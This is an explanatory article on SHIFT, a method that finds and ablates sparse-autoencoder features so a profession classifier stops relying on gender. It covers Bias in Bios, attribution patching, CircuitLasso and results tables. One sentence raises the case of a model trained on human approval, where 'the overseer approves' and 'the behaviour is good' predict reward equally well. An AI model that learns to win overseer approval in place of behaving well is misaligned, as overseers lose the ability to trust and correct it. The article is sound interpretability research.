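# Removing spurious correlations and bias by ablating dictionary features

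## Spurious cues, probes and dictionary features

Classifiers often learn to rely on spurious cues, which are properties that predict the label in the training data but are irrelevant to the task. A model meant to sort biographies by profession may end up sorting them by gender, because most of the nurses in its training data were women. Nearly all remedies need extra labelled examples in which the cue does not predict the label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposed SHIFT, a procedure that does not need them. A person reads through the internal features that drive a classifier's output, marks the ones irrelevant to the task and switches them off. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a combination of entries from a large learned dictionary.

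### A hospital in the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained image classifiers to detect pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network, so the hospital alone was a strong predictor. They scored their classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen sick case above a randomly chosen healthy one (guessing gives 0.5). A rule that ignored the image and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together.

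A neural network trained on images from those two systems scored 0.931 on new images from the same places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on images from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on images from the NIH alone. Much of the pooled score probably came from telling the two systems apart, which is easy enough that a separate network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from either one. The metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right helped reveal the source, though most other regions of the image were also enough to identify it.

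Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and held the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Strengthening the cue therefore raised the network's score on the training hospitals' images and lowered it on Indiana's. The Indiana scores are imprecise because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large for chance to explain.

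*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes the same weakness and proposes training the classifier so that its output does not depend on the direction from which the X-ray was taken. This improved results at outside hospitals, but the method requires someone to have already identified the cue.

### Biographies, professions and gender

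In the SHIFT experiment, the spurious cue is gender instead of the hospital. The data come from *Bias in Bios*, in which De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) studied how much occupation classifiers, of the kind a recruiting site might use, depend on gender. They searched sixteen snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations and removed duplicates, which left 397,340 English biographies. Professors form the largest class (118,400) and rappers the smallest (1,406). Half of the biographies have 72 tokens (words or pieces of words) or fewer. Because the opening sentence states the job, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed it from the classifier's input.

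De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns in the biography rather than asking. They reasoned that people tend to write their own professional biographies in the third person and so choose the pronoun themselves. They conceded that a binary label leaves some people out, and that they could not be sure the subjects had written the texts. The label's origin also affects any test of a debiasing method. Because gender here is defined by words such as "she" and "his", a model that processes ordinary English can recover it almost perfectly as long as those words remain in the text. The cue is therefore sure to be present, but it is also very easy for a human reader to recognise, much easier than a hospital's image-processing habits would be.

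Copies of the biography dataset differ slightly. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the version that keeps names and pronouns, with 257,478 training biographies compared with 258,370 in the original split.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that classifiers trained on all 28 occupations did worse on whichever gender was rarer in an occupation. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A simple word-count classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, so only 11.6% of the surgeons it found were women. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed such gaps but did not close them. On a sample balanced by gender and occupation, new classifiers still correctly predicted gender from the scrubbed text 65.5% to 68.2% of the time, partly from words such as "husband"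 and "mother".

Marks and colleagues cut the problem down to two professions and made it as hard as possible. They drew two sets of biographies from the collection:

- The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession agree in every example.
- The balanced set contains male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses in equal numbers, each with a label for profession and a label for gender.

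The task is to train on the ambiguous set and end up with a classifier that predicts profession correctly on the balanced set. Marks and colleagues scored classifiers on profession accuracy, agreement with the gender label, and worst-group accuracy, which is profession accuracy in whichever of the four groups the classifier does worst on.

| Classifier | Ambiguous set, profession | Balanced set, profession | Balanced set, gender | Balanced set, worst group |
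|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses profession only | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Uses gender only | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Worst-group accuracy distinguishes the top two rows most clearly. The ambiguous set cannot distinguish them, even with held-out biographies.

High average accuracy can hide the same failure in less extreme data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that waterbirds mostly appeared on water. A standard image network trained on these pictures had a test accuracy of 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 56 showed waterbirds on land.

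Those 56 pictures are disambiguating labels, meaning labelled examples in which the cue does not match the intended label. A training method can give these few examples extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues trained to minimise the worst group's loss, with strong regularisation to stop the network from memorising its training data, and raised worst-group accuracy on the birds to about 85%. The ambiguous set of biographies has no such examples. Marks and colleagues argued that real tasks can also lack them, for instance when the examples of each class come from a different source, such as a different hospital. Another of their examples is a language model trained on human approval, where "the overseer approves" and "the behaviour is good" may predict the reward equally well.

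### Why the training loss cannot choose

Write yᵢ for the profession of the person in biography xᵢ, and aᵢ for the gender, with both coded so that professor = male = 0 and nurse = female = 1. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise an average loss:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

In the ambiguous set, the gender label aᵢ equals the profession label yᵢ for every i, so the loss for predicting profession and the loss for predicting gender are the same function of θ, for any choice of ℓ. Reweighting the examples does not distinguish the two tasks, because the weights multiply identical terms. The worst-group objective, which takes the largest average loss over the groups in the training data, does not distinguish them either, because the data contain only two of the four possible groups and the labels agree in both.

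Something other than the loss has to settle which cue the classifier uses, and a toy case shows what. Suppose that the classifier's input carries profession as a signal of size s and gender as a signal of size t. Let P and G be the two labels recoded as +1 or −1, and let the classifier compute the score

u·sP + w·tG

with weights u and w that start at zero. On the ambiguous set P = G always, so the gradients for u and w are proportional to s and t. Plain gradient descent then yields weights in the same proportion, and for some positive k the score becomes k(s²P + t²G). For a female professor P and G have opposite signs, and the larger of s² and t² decides the answer. If gender is the stronger signal in the input, the classifier follows gender every time the two disagree, although its training loss gave it no reason to.

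Real activations are messier than two clean signals, but the toy case matches what Marks and colleagues observed. On the balanced set, their unmodified classifiers agreed with gender far more often than with profession. When new labels are unavailable, the toy case suggests shrinking t, the strength of gender in the input, so that the same training data and loss yield a classifier that uses profession. This requires finding the model's internal representation of gender.

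### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens and assigns each one a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, so the vector accumulates the contributions of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model's activations at any point are the numbers that an input produces there.

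Marks and colleagues used two openly available models: Pythia-70M, a very small research model with six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, a larger one from Google with 26. To turn them into classifiers they added a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations while the model itself stays frozen. They took the residual stream at one layer, hₜ(x) for token t, averaged it over the T tokens of the biography and fitted a logistic regression to the average:

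z(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ(x)

P(nurse | x) = σ(w·z(x) + c)

The vector w holds the weights, c is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training changes only w and c. Averaging counts every token equally, so each "she" in a biography shifts z in roughly the same direction, and a text with many pronouns shifts it repeatedly.

Marks and colleagues chose the penultimate layer for Pythia based on accuracy on held-out ambiguous data. For Gemma, many layers did equally well on that test, so they used the balanced set, for this decision only, to pick the layer whose probe generalised worst. This gave SHIFT the most room to improve, so the Gemma experiment starts from a deliberately bad case.

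### From neurons to dictionary features

The individual coordinates of an activation vector, called neurons, are mostly hard to interpret because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to find gender by looking at neurons one at a time. The usual explanation is that models represent many more concepts than they have coordinates, so they store each concept as a direction that mixes many coordinates. Marks and colleagues show a neuron with a large effect on the profession classifier that is active at the beginnings and ends of sentences and also on words with capital letters or numbers. It is unclear whether this neuron has more to do with gender or with profession.

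A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions instead. It splits an activation vector x as follows:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a direction of length one, and the set of all the vᵢ is the dictionary. The number fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, is the strength of direction i in the activation x. A direction together with its strength is a feature, which some papers call a latent. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input. The SAE error term, ε(x), is what remains of x after subtracting the other terms. Including it makes the equation exact, so rewriting an activation in this form doesn't change the model's computation until someone edits one of the terms.

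For Pythia the dictionary has 64 times as many directions as x has coordinates. With so many available, any vector has countless decompositions, and the training objective favours those that use few directions at once. The SAE first computes the strengths from x by a linear map, sets negative values to zero and adds up the corresponding directions to get a reconstruction x̂. Training then minimises

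‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

over a large body of ordinary text, about two billion tokens in this case. The squared term penalises poor reconstruction. The sum penalises the use of many features, with λ setting the exchange rate between the two. Fixing the length of each vᵢ at one closes a loophole, since otherwise the network could shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every vᵢ to escape the penalty at no cost. In Pythia's residual stream this left between roughly 50 and 110 features active on an average token, out of more than 32,000. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. Wu and colleagues, for example, used a variant that keeps the k largest strengths, with k at 32 or 64, and sets all others to zero.

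This training uses no labels, and its objective does not require features to match human concepts, though many have been found to do so. Marks and colleagues had people rate the interpretability of Pythia's features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and random neurons 32.6. Among the units with the largest effect on the profession classifier, features averaged 81.5 and neurons 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited through a Slack channel, and Marks and colleagues expected a random sample of people to disagree more. Still, individual features are often easy to interpret. One becomes active on female-related words in biographies of women and raises the probability of words such as "husband" and "née". Another becomes active on "nurse" and "RN".

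The error term, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to capture, is the weak point of the method. An earlier version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reported that it made up 1–15% of the variance of the activations, and figures in the published version imply about 17% for one of Pythia's attention blocks. Its share of the variance may understate its importance. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error terms in a test of grammar, the model's performance fell severely, so they keep the error terms in the computation. But error terms can't be interpreted as features, so a person who searches the dictionary for gender features will miss any gender information the error terms contain.

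### Zero ablation and mean ablation

To ablate a feature is to fix its strength at a constant value while the rest of the model runs as before. Zero ablation sets the strength to zero, which amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from the activation:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

The layers above then compute their outputs from x′ in place of x, and the change carries through to the probe. Mean ablation sets the strength to its average f̄ᵢ over some dataset:

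x′ = x − (fᵢ(x) − f̄ᵢ) vᵢ

Setting a feature to zero or to its mean stops it from varying between inputs, so a classifier cannot use it. Zero is an ordinary value for an SAE feature, since most features are off on most tokens. A neuron is rarely at zero, so forcing it there can push the model into a state that it never reaches on real text, and mean ablation is milder. Marks and colleagues therefore used zero ablation for the features in the profession classifier and mean ablation when they ran a comparison with neurons. Neither method changes the error term, so any gender information that the dictionary missed still reaches the later layers and the probe.

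## How features are found, judged and ablated

SHIFT is short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts from a classifier that already relies on the cue, the data used to train it, and sparse autoencoders for the language model underneath. Marks and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps:

1. Compute the classifier's feature circuit, which is the small set of features, with the links between them, that most affects its output on the training data.
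2. Have a person inspect every feature in the circuit and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the features that the person judged irrelevant.
4. Optionally, train the classifier further on the same data.

Only the second step adds information. Nothing in the ambiguous set separates profession from gender, and the other steps use no further labels, so the distinction has to come from the person's knowledge of what the task is about.

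An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, makes the steps easier to follow. It computes a logit, the number that the sigmoid function turns into the probability of "nurse", from three features that are each either 0 or 1:

logit = 5 × feminine pronouns + 2 × nursing words − 2 × academic words − 2.5

Suppose that feminine pronouns occur in every woman's biography and in no man's. Suppose also that every nurse's biography has nursing words and no academic words, and that the reverse holds for professors. The classifier predicts "nurse" when the logit is above zero.

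| Biography | Logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Male professor | −4.5 | professor |
| Female nurse | 4.5 | nurse |
| Male nurse | −0.5 | professor |
| Female professor | 0.5 | nurse |

The classifier is right about the top two groups, which make up the ambiguous set, and wrong about the other two. It therefore predicts profession correctly for half of the balanced set, and its prediction always matches gender.

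### The indirect effect of a feature

To find out which features matter, one needs a number for how badly the classifier does on a given biography x. Marks and colleagues use

m(x) = −log C(y | x)

where C(y | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession y. This metric is zero when the classifier is certain and right, and it rises as that probability falls.

The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the feature goes to zero and the model recomputes everything after it:

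IE(m; a; x) = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

Here a is the feature's strength on one token, and do(a = 0) is causal inference notation for setting a to zero regardless of its inputs. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature.

Researchers more often define the effect with a pair of inputs. In their grammar experiments, Marks and colleagues run the model on "The teacher", replace one component's value with its value on "The teachers", and measure how much the model's preference between "is" and "are" shifts. A biography has no matched partner, so for the classifier they replace the value with zero. Writing partners by hand, for example by swapping the gender in each biography, would require knowing the cue in advance.

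For a female nurse, the invented classifier has a logit of 4.5. It gives "nurse" a probability of 0.989, so m is 0.011. Setting the pronoun feature to zero lowers the logit to −0.5 and the probability to 0.378, and raises m to 0.974. The indirect effect of the pronoun feature is the difference, 0.963. The same calculation for the nursing feature gives 0.068, about a fourteenth as much.

On the ambiguous set, the pronoun and nursing features both have positive indirect effects because both help the classifier, and the pronoun feature helps more. The indirect effect can show that the classifier uses a feature, but not whether it should.

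### Estimating effects with gradients

Computing exact indirect effects takes a separate run of the model for every feature on every token. Features that are off can be skipped, since setting them to zero changes nothing. But the averages that Marks and colleagues publish for Pythia's dictionaries imply that about 1,500 features are active on each token in the layers up to the probe, so a 72-token biography would still need more than 100,000 runs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) describes the same obstacle for language models in general, where the computation grows with both the number of components and the number of prompts.

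Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a straight-line estimate. It takes the slope of the metric at the feature's actual strength and assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero:

IE ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, finds the slopes for all features in one backward pass. For feature i, with direction vᵢ in activation x, the chain rule gives the slope as ∇ₓm · vᵢ, the rate at which the loss m changes as x moves along vᵢ.

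Marks and colleagues rewrite each activation inside the running model as its features plus the SAE error term, which is the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction. If the error term were recomputed whenever a feature changed, it would cancel the change, and every feature would appear to have a slope of zero. They therefore treat the error term as a constant when they compute the features' slopes. They also compute an indirect effect for the error term, so it can appear in the circuit next to the features.

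The straight-line estimate fails when the loss is nonlinear between a and zero. With the invented classifier, the slope of m with respect to the pronoun feature is −0.055 for the female nurse, so attribution patching gives an effect of 0.055, but the true effect is 0.963. The classifier is already almost certain, and weakening the pronoun feature slightly would hardly change that. Most of the rise in the loss comes as the feature is weakened further and the logit approaches and then passes zero.

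Marks and colleagues compared estimated effects with exact ones on 30 inputs from one of their grammar tasks. Attribution patching was mostly accurate, but it underestimated the effects of features in the first layer's MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. *AtP* (2024), a systematic study of the method, identifies two kinds of failure that make it miss important components. One occurs when attention is saturated. Attention weights come from a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. When a single token already has nearly all the weight, small changes in the scores barely affect it. The slope is then close to zero, even if a large change in the scores would redirect the attention completely.

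The estimates can also be too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared them with exact effects for links between model components and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). On the fitted line, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. In the case the study examined closely, the loss changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change.

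One possible repair is to add a curvature term to the estimate. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error into a dominant quadratic term, which takes one extra second-derivative calculation, and a smaller cubic remainder. This correction works if the change is modest, but in the invented example the change moves the logit by five units, and adding the quadratic term only raises the estimate from 0.055 to 0.191.

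Marks and colleagues chose a slower estimate based on integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points along the way:

IE ≈ −a · (1/10) Σ ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at strengths 0, 0.1a, 0.2a, …, 0.9a

At each point the model runs again with the feature fixed at the intermediate strength. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses the same scheme for features, also with ten steps and a baseline of zero. It multiplies the change in the feature by an average slope in place of the slope at one end. Here are the estimates for the pronoun feature in the female nurse's biography:

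| Method | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|
| Exact, by ablation | 0.963 |
| Attribution patching (one gradient) | 0.055 |
| One gradient plus the quadratic term | 0.191 |
| Integrated gradients (ten steps) | 1.121 |

The ten-step estimate is about 16% too high because its points include the steep end at zero and leave out the flat end at full strength. It would still rank the pronoun feature far above the nursing feature. In the grammar test, Marks and colleagues found that integrated gradients corrected most of the inaccuracy in the early layers, so they used it for their experiments.

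The ten-step average takes more compute because a single backward pass no longer covers the whole model. Changing a feature in one layer changes the features above it, so the averaging has to proceed through the network stage by stage. The extra compute grows with the number of steps and the model's depth.

### From single effects to a circuit

Marks and colleagues sum each feature's estimated effects over all the tokens in a biography, then average these totals over the biographies, so each feature appears in the circuit once. In the grammar tasks they keep token positions separate, because every sentence follows the same template and the subject is always in the same place. Biographies have no template, so words at the same position in different biographies are unrelated, and a feature for "she" should count wherever the word appears.

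Averaging also determines which features can drop out. If a feature is active in half of the biographies, averaging halves its effect. In the invented example, the pronoun feature scores 0.963 on female nurses and zero on male professors, for an average of 0.48, while nursing words and academic words each average 0.034. A feature that pushed every biography towards "nurse" would help on the nurses and hurt on the professors, so its average could be near zero despite its large effect on each text.

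A feature enters the circuit if the absolute value of its averaged effect exceeds a node threshold. For the Pythia classifier, this threshold was 0.1, which, as a change in the natural logarithm, corresponds to cutting the probability of the correct answer by about a tenth. Links between features have a separate threshold of 0.01. The weight of a link from feature u to a later feature d is the change in m when d alone takes the value it would have if u were off, with everything in between held at its normal value. This isolates the direct influence of u on d. Marks and colleagues estimate this weight with gradients too. The links help show how information moves through the model, but the ablation doesn't use them.

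The Pythia circuit contained 67 features and the Gemma circuit 46.

The threshold controls how much a person has to read, and it also controls how much of the classifier's behaviour the reader gets to see. Marks and colleagues measured that coverage on the grammar tasks with a score they call faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the performance of the full model, m(C) is its performance when everything outside the circuit C is set to its average, and m(∅) is its performance when everything is set to its average. About 100 features and error terms were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. Explaining half took around 1,500 neurons for Pythia and 50,000 for Gemma. The comparison somewhat favors features, because an error term counts as one item but is a whole vector, and because the test skipped the first third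 of each circuit, where features respond to particular words. Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that kept the circuits they annotated by hand to a manageable size. One annotated circuit for Pythia, with 86 items, had a faithfulness of 0.21, as did one for Gemma with 223 items, so a circuit small enough for a person to read in full may account for only about a fifth of the model's performance on a task.

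The threshold is riskier when a model stores the same information in several features, because indirect effects are measured one feature at a time. Suppose the invented classifier had two pronoun features, one for "she" and one for "her", each adding 2.5 to the logit in place of a single feature that adds 5. Switching off one of them for a female nurse leaves the logit at 2.0, and the effect averaged over the ambiguous set is 0.058. Neither feature reaches the threshold of 0.1, so the inspector sees neither, although switching off both has an effect of 0.48, the same as the single feature had.

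### What the inspector sees

For each feature in the circuit, the inspector gets two kinds of evidence. The first is a set of excerpts from a large general corpus that activate the feature most, with the active words highlighted. The second shows how the feature influences the model's output. In the earlier version of their work, Marks and colleagues looked at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated the feature. For the published version, they used Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, which displays the feature's direct effect on the scores of the possible next words.

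The text that activates a feature and the words the feature makes more likely can each help correct a misreading of the other. For example, a feature active on "her" might track women or possessives of any gender, and the words it makes more likely can help decide which. When Marks and colleagues had people rate features for interpretability, they noticed that raters tended to describe a feature by topic, such as text about politics, and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns.

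All of this evidence concerns the language model's behaviour on general text, and none of it shows the biographies or the feature's contribution to the answers "nurse" and "professor". The inspector has to infer from a feature's behaviour on web pages and books what it is probably doing inside the classifier. The benefit is that the inspection needs no further biographies, labelled or unlabelled.

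The inspector judges whether a feature is relevant to telling professors from nurses, not whether it is about gender, and so doesn't need to guess the spurious cue in advance. If the ambiguous set had also contained only British professors and only American nurses, features for British spelling would have shown up in the circuit, and an inspector could have removed them for the same reason. Marks and colleagues did know the cue in their own test, and they concede that labels may vary between annotators.

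They judged 55 of Pythia's 67 features and 43 of Gemma's 46 to be irrelevant. Many of the features in the Pythia circuit detect gendered pronouns or names. The features they kept include one for nursing words and one for passages about science and academia.

Several features in Gemma can't be judged because they are active mainly on the token that starts every text and the words they promote reveal little. Their indirect effects can still be large. Marks and colleagues did not inspect or ablate them, so the features remain in the classifier along with the error terms.

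### Ablating in the model and retraining the probe

Marks and colleagues set each rejected feature to zero inside the language model, at the feature's own location. That location may be the output of an attention block, the output of an MLP or the residual stream. In Pythia, it may also be the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Their example feature for female-related words is in the attention output of Pythia's fourth layer.

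Removing a feature at its source, rather than just before the probe, can keep later layers from using it to form other features. For instance, a later layer may combine gender with something else into a feature for women in medicine, which doesn't form if the gender input is gone. But removing it there can also change the activations that reach the probe in unintended ways, and the probe's weights were fitted to the original activations.

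In the invented classifier, ablating the pronoun feature leaves

logit = 2 × nursing words − 2 × academic words − 2.5

Professors have a logit of −4.5 and nurses −0.5, so every answer is "professor". The two remaining features still separate the professions perfectly. The only error is in the constant, which training set at −2.5 to offset the +5 from the pronouns, and that +5 is now gone.

Retraining fixes this. If only the constant can change, the loss on the ambiguous set is lowest when the constant is 0, because professors are then at −2 and nurses at +2, equally far from the boundary.

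| Stage | Ambiguous set, profession | Balanced set, profession | Balanced set, gender | Balanced set, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Pronoun feature ablated | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Constant retrained | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The middle row contains a warning about the gender column. Its ideal value is 50%, and the ablated classifier reaches it while giving the same answer to everybody. On a balanced set with two professions, the gender score obeys a simple identity. Let A be the accuracy on the biographies where gender and profession agree (male professors and female nurses), and B the accuracy where they conflict. A correct answer matches the gender label in the first kind and contradicts it in the second, so

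gender score = 1/2 + (A − B)/2

A gender score of 50% therefore means that A equals B, whether both are 100%, as in the bottom row, or 50%, as in the middle row. It shows that the errors no longer lean towards gender, but it doesn't measure how many errors there are. A gender score should therefore be reported with a profession score, and preferably with worst-group accuracy as well.

In the middle row, accuracy on the ambiguous set drops from 100% to 50%, so the damage is visible without disambiguating labels. This is why the ambiguous set is enough to repair the probe, even though it can't be used to choose between the two cues. Marks and colleagues extract new activations for the ambiguous set from the ablated model and retrain only the probe on them.

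Retraining the probe on the same data can give a different result because ablation has changed the probe's input. If profession is now the stronger signal in the activations, the retrained probe relies on profession, as in the toy case of two signals, so ablation doesn't have to remove gender completely. But if the inspector missed too many gender features, or the error terms carry too much of the cue, gender remains the stronger signal and the probe will learn to use it again.

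Retraining a real probe has to change more than its constant. Marks and colleagues removed 43 of the 46 features in Gemma's circuit, leaving three of the features with the largest effect on the original classifier. The model still contains thousands of other features, some of which carry weaker information about profession that the original probe had little reason to use when gender was so easy to read. Retraining lets the probe give those features more weight. On the balanced set, ablation alone greatly improved the Pythia classifier, while the Gemma classifier recovered most of its accuracy only after retraining.

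### A cheaper search with sparse regression

Finding the circuit requires gradients through the whole model at ten strengths per feature, and the computation grows with the size of the model. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei et al., 2026) proposes CircuitLasso, which replaces the interventions with a statistical fit. The name comes from the lasso, a linear regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients and so sets most of them to zero.

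For the biographies, they record the feature strengths at one layer of the model, average them over the tokens of each text, and collect the averages in a vector z with one entry per feature. Then they look for the coefficients A that minimise

prediction loss(y, A·z) + λ Σᵢ |Aᵢ|

over the ambiguous set, where y is again the profession. The result is a sparse linear classifier that reads features directly. Features with large coefficients go to a person, who picks out the ones associated with gender. Yin and colleagues inspect a feature by collecting words that activate it across many texts, and then test the guess by changing a word. One feature of theirs seemed to respond to words ending in "-self". In the sentence "He said that himself was hungry" its strength on "himself" was 1.35, and it fell to zero when they put "him" in that place.

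CircuitLasso sets the gender features to zero and passes the remaining feature strengths straight to its sparse classifier, with or without retraining it. The language model doesn't run again, so this is faster than SHIFT. SHIFT puts the edited features back into the model's activations along with the error terms, whereas CircuitLasso's classifier never receives the error term. Gender information in the error term therefore can't affect the classifier's answers, but any profession information there is lost too.

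Yin and colleagues timed both methods on the profession task and added Gemma-2-9B, a larger model from the same family. Times are in seconds and exclude the human inspector's work.

| Model | SHIFT: features selected | SHIFT: time | SHIFT: time with retraining | CircuitLasso: features selected | CircuitLasso: time | CircuitLasso: time with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49 | 257.6 | 356.3 | 41 | 36.5 | 61.9 |
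| Gemma-2-2B | 65 | 371.2 | 476.8 | 55 | 47.2 | 72.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71 | 908.4 | 1,056.0 | 59 | 107.4 | 125.2 |

Without retraining, CircuitLasso was about seven times as fast as SHIFT on Pythia and more than eight times as fast on Gemma-2-9B, and Yin and colleagues report comparable accuracies. The comparison is uneven, though, because SHIFT searched for features throughout the network, while CircuitLasso fitted a classifier to a single layer. Yin and colleagues present the biography task as a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of circuit discovery across layers. Their run of SHIFT also selected different numbers of features than the original circuits, which had 67 and 46.

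For a model of Pythia's size, CircuitLasso's faster computation saves less than four minutes compared with SHIFT. Its shorter list of features saves more time, since an inspector who spends one minute on each feature needs 41 minutes instead of 49. Faster computation matters more for very large models, because gradients take longer to compute as models grow, while the list doesn't necessarily get longer.

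Yin and colleagues separately tested the accuracy of their search on 16 small synthetic transformers whose true circuits are known and on one circuit in a real model. The components were parts of the network itself, not dictionary features. CircuitLasso got 3.16 links wrong on average, compared with 2.98 for attribution patching with integrated gradients, and took 16.3 seconds per case, compared with 49.1. On the synthetic models, CircuitLasso found 40% of the true links on average and integrated gradients found 49%. These results don't transfer directly to SHIFT, which needs a list of important features rather than a correct set of links. But both methods missed more than half the true links on average, even in tiny networks, which gives some reason for caution about the completeness of any circuit.

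In the ambiguous set, regression coefficients reflect correlation with the label, and Yin and colleagues warn against reading them as exact causal effects. When several features carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to put the weight on one and leave the others at zero. If two features both track "she", the inspector may see only one of them. Once that feature is ablated, a retrained classifier can use the other, which predicts the ambiguous labels just as well.

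## The profession classifier experiment

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on two classifiers, one built on Pythia-70M and the other on Gemma-2-2B. The probes read the residual stream at layer 4 for Pythia and layer 22 for Gemma, and both were trained on the ambiguous set for one epoch. They ablated 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's, then evaluated the classifiers on the balanced set.

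Marks and colleagues trained Pythia's dictionaries themselves, including one for the embedding layer, but for Gemma they used existing dictionaries of 16,384 features each from Gemma Scope, a public collection. They left out Gemma Scope's dictionaries for the embedding layer because these were small and experimental. They could therefore remove a feature for "she" where the word enters the model in Pythia, but only from the first layer's attention and MLP outputs onwards in Gemma.

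### Results

All figures are percentages on the balanced set. The ideal gender score is 50, and the other two scores should be as high as possible.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
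| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The oracle is a probe that Marks and colleagues trained at the same layer on the balanced set, using the true profession labels. It measures how well a linear probe can do when gender and profession are not confounded in the training data. Gemma's oracle reached 95.0%, even though Marks and colleagues had picked that layer because the original probe generalised worst there. The activations therefore contained the information about profession, but the original probe relied on gender instead.

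On their project page, Marks and colleagues claim that SHIFT performs as well as training directly on a balanced dataset. With retraining, SHIFT does match that baseline's average accuracy on both models, and it nearly matches its worst-group accuracy on Gemma (92.9% against 93.1%). On Pythia, SHIFT's worst-group accuracy is 2.9 points lower than the baseline's. These are strong results for a method that uses no disambiguating labels, but *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports almost the same Pythia results, 93.7% average and 89.2% worst-group accuracy, after deleting gendered words from the biographies.

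### The random and neuron comparisons

For the random row, Marks and colleagues ablated the same number of features as in SHIFT but chose them at random. Little changed on either model. This rules out the possibility that the editing procedure itself improves the classifier, for example by disturbing the activations in a generally helpful way.

Ablating 55 random features is a fairly weak control, though. In every Pythia dictionary, at most 45% of the features activated at all on a test batch of 512 tokens, and a typical biography has about 72 tokens. Many of the random features were probably inactive on nearly all of the biographies, so ablating them did nothing there. A harder control would choose features at random from those active on biographies, or from the circuit.

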